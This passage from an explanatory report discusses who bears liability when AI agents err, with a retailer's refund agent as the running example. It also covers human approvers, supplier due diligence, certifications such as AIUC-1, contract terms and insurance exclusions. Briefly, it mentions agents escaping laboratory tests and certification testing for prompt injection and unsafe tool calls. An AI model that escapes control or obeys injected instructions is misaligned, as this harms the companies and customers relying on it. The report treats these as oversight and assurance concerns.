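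But control is often hard to establish, as the kettle case shows, and a shopper who is owed $50 can't afford an expert to divide the blame among four companies. A deployer might even buy a product it can't inspect so that it controls less and owes less. The best answer to the first problem is joint liability, because the victim doesn't have to prove each company's share of the blame. The best answer to the second is that the deployer can be held responsible for choosing a product it can't control.

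The views are easier to reconcile if the question of who pays the customer is separated from who bears the final cost. The retailer should pay the customer promptly, and the companies can then divide the cost according to what each controlled and could have known. If the retailer is bankrupt, this fails and victims need a direct claim against a supplier. The EU directive gives them one for injuries but not for lost money.

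Executives are just as divided. In IBM's survey, 20% wanted deployers and vendors to share liability proportionally, 14% wanted the vendor to bear it, and 19% said it should rest on a regulatory framework that isn't yet adequately in place.

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of parliament want them reinstated, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argues that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that Act mainly sets out what companies must do, and leaves open how a person would recover a financial loss.

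Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the debate also covers harm that agents cause during testing. Under the product liability directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive could therefore fail to cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test, and van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover testing and development.

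### Approvers who take the blame

When a clerk approves an agent's wrong refund, the clerk is the easiest person to blame, because the record names the clerk but not the manager who set the workload or the engineer who designed the screen. A company can therefore add an approver who is held responsible for every decision even though they improve few of them.

Suppose the retailer gives a clerk one hour to approve 200 refunds, or 18 seconds each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw only a short description typically took about that long, and they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The manager who chose that pace should answer for the bad refunds the clerk approves because of it.

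Even a good approver misses some errors. If two of the 200 daily refunds are wrong and clerks catch 80% of the errors, they will still approve about 146 wrong refunds a year. The retailer accepted that number when it set 80% as its minimum, so a single missed error doesn't show that a clerk was careless.

In a survey of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Seventy percent of the executives said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track.

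Better records don't necessarily solve this. Cheng and colleagues want records that help assign responsibility to both human and AI participants. But an agent can't compensate anyone, so any blame the retailer assigns to it has to pass to a person or the company. The clerk whose name is on the approval is the most likely to be blamed.

Before blaming an approver, the retailer should establish four things from the records:

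- The screen showed the fact that made the refund wrong.
- The clerk had enough time to notice it.
- The clerk could refuse without missing a target or needing a manager's permission.
- A refusal would have stopped the payment.

If any of these was missing, the owner answers for the error. Shi and DiFranzo likewise point out that approval given after a payment comes too late to matter.

One objection is that clerks who never face consequences will stop looking for errors. The retailer can address this by judging clerks on the planted errors they catch over several months instead of on the one real error that reached a customer. A clerk who has enough time and information but still misses most planted errors needs training or different work. If most clerks miss them, the owner has to change the approval process or stop counting it as a safeguard.

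## What customers ask of a supplier: certificates, contracts and insurance

A retailer that buys its refund agent instead of building it can still test the agent's decisions, and its own payment system can still block a $250 refund. But the retailer can't read all of the supplier's instructions to the model or check who at the supplier sees customers' messages, and it may not notice when the supplier changes models. For all three, it depends on the supplier's answers, outside certificates and the contract.

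### What to ask before signing

Buyers often begin with a standard questionnaire, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Its questions follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which lists 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Alliance's older questionnaire for cloud services asks one question per control. Rescana, which sells software for checking suppliers, says the supplier answers yes, no or not applicable and can add a justification. If the AI version works the same way, the retailer will receive about 247 short answers, many of which have little to do with refunds.

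The retailer can also learn very little from a yes. Under the matrix's heading "Independent Assessments", a supplier could truthfully answer yes because an auditor once reviewed its office network. The retailer learns more from the supplier's justification, and even more from the supporting document. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to these questionnaires, recommends extra questions about design, memory, planning and autonomy when the supplier sells agents.

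For the refund desk, eight requests cover most of what the retailer needs to know.

| Request | A useful answer | An answer that should worry the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Which companies receive customers' messages, how long each keeps them, and whether any of them trains models on them | "We follow best practice" |
| Model and subcontractors | The exact model version and the name of every company involved | "We use leading models" |
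| Tests on the retailer's own claims | The agent's decision on each claim | An average score on the supplier's test set |
| Access design | Each tool, with the narrowest credential that it needs | One account that can do everything |
| Log export | Every run, with tool inputs and refused calls | A dashboard that shows the last 30 days |
| Model changes | Notice in advance, and time to retest | Release notes after the change |
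| Incident history | Dates, causes, time to detection and repairs | "None", with no account of how the supplier looks for incidents |
| Exit terms | The return of all records, the deletion of copies, and a date on which credentials end | "Available on request" |

For the test, the retailer should send old claims without the clerks' decisions or any personal details the agent doesn't need. It should also hold back a second set of claims, in case the supplier adjusts its agent to fit the first.

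The list of subcontractors can show whether two suppliers depend on the same company's model. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Even if the retailer keeps a second supplier as a backup, the failure of one model may stop both agents from working.

### What suppliers publish without being asked

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents in their index. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share was highest for agents that businesses use to automate their work, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications.

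Most of the products had no published safety results. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers could document third-party testing for only three products (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), all from companies that develop their own models.

Certificates of compliance are much easier to find. Of the 30 products, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lists SOC 2 among its compliance credentials and names the firm that did its penetration test, but publishes neither the test's method nor its results. Four products, including Breeze, had no documented way for a user to stop an agent, so the retailer should also ask whether users can do this.

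An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public by the end of 2025. Suppliers may show test results to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Only four of the 30 gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to correct their entries. The index also leaves out specialised agents, so it would not include a product that only handles refunds. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found little information about safety, but the two editions cover products selected in different ways, so comparing them can't show a trend.

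### What an outside assessor examines

Some kinds of outside assurance test what an agent does, while others examine only how its supplier is run.

| Assurance | What the assessor examines | Does it test the agent's behaviour? | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the supplier's stated controls worked | No | It covers a past period, often 6 to 12 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The supplier's policies, roles and processes for managing AI | No | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
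| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent and the safeguards around it | Yes, in test scenarios | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
| Independent security test | Whether hired testers can break in or misuse the system | Only if the supplier asks for that | It describes one version on the days of the test |

For a SOC 2 report, the supplier describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm gives its opinion on them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. Fini, a vendor of customer-service agents, says this period is six to twelve months. The auditor might confirm that a second engineer reviewed every change to the agent's instructions, but would not check whether the new instructions led the agent to refund $95 for a $45 kettle.

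The retailer should read the whole report, because it lists the controls that failed during the period and those that the auditor assumed the customer would operate, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. The AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, has proposed updates to the criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

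ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. A certified supplier of a refund agent must have a process for assessing the agent's risks, but it can follow that process carefully and still sell an agent that misreads gift-card rules.

AIUC-1 is the standard that comes closest to covering what the retailer wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 to cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to assess suppliers against it, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026).

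1. The supplier chooses which agents to submit, and AIUC looks for gaps in their safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the supplier close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for invented answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs.
4. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

The process usually takes four to eight weeks. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which supplies customer-service agents, adds that the certificate does not guarantee safety and that buyers should ask for the full report.

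In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser objects to AIUC writing the standard, running the tests, issuing the certificate and selling insurance that the certificate makes possible. The supplier also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to the arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies took payment from the companies they rated.

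AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because their insurance business would take losses when certified agents fail. This incentive is real, but its strength depends on how many certified suppliers buy the insurance and how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. If a certified agent without such a policy fails, the failure harms only AIUC's reputation.

Other endorsements are less independent than they seem. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now lets suppliers display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, but the Alliance is one of the standard's technical contributors. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification in October. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Zeltser's objection applies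 to the joint scheme if AIUC still runs the technical tests, so a buyer should ask who runs them.

### When a genuine certificate proves little

Certificates cover particular products. UiPath (2026), which sells automation software and contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, had its document-reading product IXP, its Agents and its Autopilot certified. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, had its Field Agents certified. The accounting firm KPMG's certificate covers a platform called aIQ Capture, according to CFO Dive. BlackLine, which sells software for finance departments, announced its certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

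A supplier's certificate can be genuine but not cover the agent it is selling. For example, the supplier might have a certificate for an agent that answers customers' questions, but sell the retailer a newer agent that pays refunds. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what to submit for certification. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The retailer can copy those details into the contract and ask the supplier to confirm that they match what it will deliver.

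Certificates can also be older than the model. If the supplier replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, the new one could decide 180,000 refund claims in the 90 days before the next test. The annual certificate would not change, so the retailer should ask for the latest retest results and the model version tested. A SOC 2 report has a similar gap, because the period it covers ends before the auditor finishes writing it.

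The choice of test cases matters even when the tests cover the right product and model. UiPath reports that outside evaluators put its products through more than 2,000 scenarios, but not how many the agents failed. KPMG reports more than 900 tests with no critical or major vulnerabilities, though there may have been minor ones. The retailer couldn't learn from either number how an agent handles its gift cards, because a supplier's tests may not include any.

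### Turning evidence into obligations

A test report gives the retailer no right to compensation when the agent fails. The contract largely determines how the retailer and the supplier divide the cost, whatever the law lets a shopper claim.

Suppose the supplier charges $0.50 per claim, or $365,000 a year. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Even after a full year, that is less than the $400,000 the agent could pay out in one bad day. After one month, the cap is only about $30,000. The retailer should ask for a fixed liability cap based on its largest plausible loss, which is $225,000 if the agent can pay out at most $75,000 a day and runs for a three-day weekend without staff. Many contracts also exclude "indirect" losses, so this one should state that wrongly paid refunds are a direct loss.

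An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims, usually claims by outsiders. It might cover the retailer if shoppers sue because the supplier leaked their messages, but it won't cover the retailer's losses from overpaid refunds unless the contract includes them.

Service levels set a minimum standard, often for availability. A promise of 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, but it does not cover whether the agent's decisions are right, so an agent that pays every fraudulent claim could still meet it.

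The retailer could add a limit of one wrong decision in 1,000, measured on the 100 random claims that its clerk already checks each day. An agent exactly at the limit would average three errors in a month's 3,000 checks and make eight or more in about 1% of months. An agent that gets 0.5% of decisions wrong would make eight or more in 98% of months. Eight errors in a month is therefore a fair trigger for compensation, if both sides agree beforehand who settles disputed cases.

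Other terms depend on a few words that are easy to overlook.

| Term | Wording that gives little protection | Wording that would help the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | The supplier provides its yearly SOC 2 report | After an incident, the retailer's auditor may also examine traces, settings and change logs |
| Log retention | The supplier keeps logs "as long as necessary" | The retailer gets a daily export; the supplier keeps the rest for a year and pauses deletion on request |
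| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of confirming a security breach | Within 24 hours of suspecting wrong payments or unauthorised access |
| Model changes | The supplier may improve the service at any time | 30 days' notice, with the old model available until the retailer has retested |

If the supplier only has to report an incident after "confirming" it, it can delay the report for as long as it keeps investigating. A duty to report a "security breach" doesn't cover the kettle refund, because nobody broke in. Thirty days' notice of a change gives the retailer time to repeat its tests beforehand.

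A small retailer may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. It can still choose a short contract, keep enough trained clerks to take over, and set its own limit on payments, none of which requires the supplier's agreement.

### What insurance covers in 2026

For years, general business policies covered some AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three of them.

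| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The definition covers any trained system that can create text, so it would include the refund agent. A wrong refund is a financial loss, which general liability insurance normally wouldn't cover even without the exclusion. The exclusion matters more if the agent tells a shopper that a damaged kettle is safe to use and the shopper gets burned.

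Lyons expects disputes over the words "arising out of". If the agent drafts the advice and a clerk edits and sends it, the insurer and the retailer could disagree about whether AI caused the injury. When Insurance Journal reported on these exclusions in July, no leading court case had settled how to read them, and nobody knew how many insurers would adopt them. McMullin, a lawyer, told the magazine that more insurers were seeking regulators' permission to use the forms, but that some might prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

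The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that include errors and omissions cover, which pays for financial losses from professional mistakes. A supplier may rely on such cover to pay its indemnity to the retailer. If the supplier's policy excludes AI, the retailer can recover only what the supplier can pay from its own funds. A certificate of insurance often shows the policy's limit but not its exclusions, so the retailer should ask for those as well.

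Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report. QBE says its policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But most cyber policies are designed to cover security events, such as unauthorised access, and an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner gave it. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat that as a cyber event. The $95 kettle refund involved no attacker or stolen credential, so an ordinary cyber policy probably wouldn't cover the overpayments.

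Special policies cover some of this gap. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL insure against risks such as a model performing worse than expected or giving false information. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists standalone AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. A $2 million limit would equal five days of the refund agent's worst possible payouts with no daily cap, or 26 days with the $75,000 daily cap. The retailer would have to check that the policy covers its own overpayments as well as claims by others.

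Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, so some want evidence about the particular agent. AIUC links its insurance to certification. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, Insurance Business, 2026). In the same article, Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Her company wants to supply underwriters with the evidence they lack, so it benefits if they think their current evidence is inadequate. The retailer could give an insurer its error rates, payment caps and stop drills, which describe its likely losses better than a general security questionnaire does.

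### If the retailer could obtain only three

The retailer should give top priority to a test of the agent on its own refund claims, because no certificate shows how the agent applies the retailer's rules. The test should use claims the supplier hasn't seen, and the results should include the model version.

The second thing to ask for is advance notice of model changes, with access to the old model until the retailer has retested. Otherwise, the supplier could replace the model the next day, and the retailer would be relying on test results for an agent it no longer uses.

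The third item is a complete export of the agent's logs. The retailer's payment records show that $95 left the account, but the supplier may be the only one with a record of what the model received and requested.

An AIUC-1 certificate for the same agent would come fourth, since the testing behind it includes attacks the retailer may not know how to attempt. Liability caps and insurance rank lower here because the retailer can limit its losses through its own payment system. If the supplier's software made the payments and the retailer couldn't limit them, a liability cap high enough to cover the largest plausible loss should replace the log export in third place.
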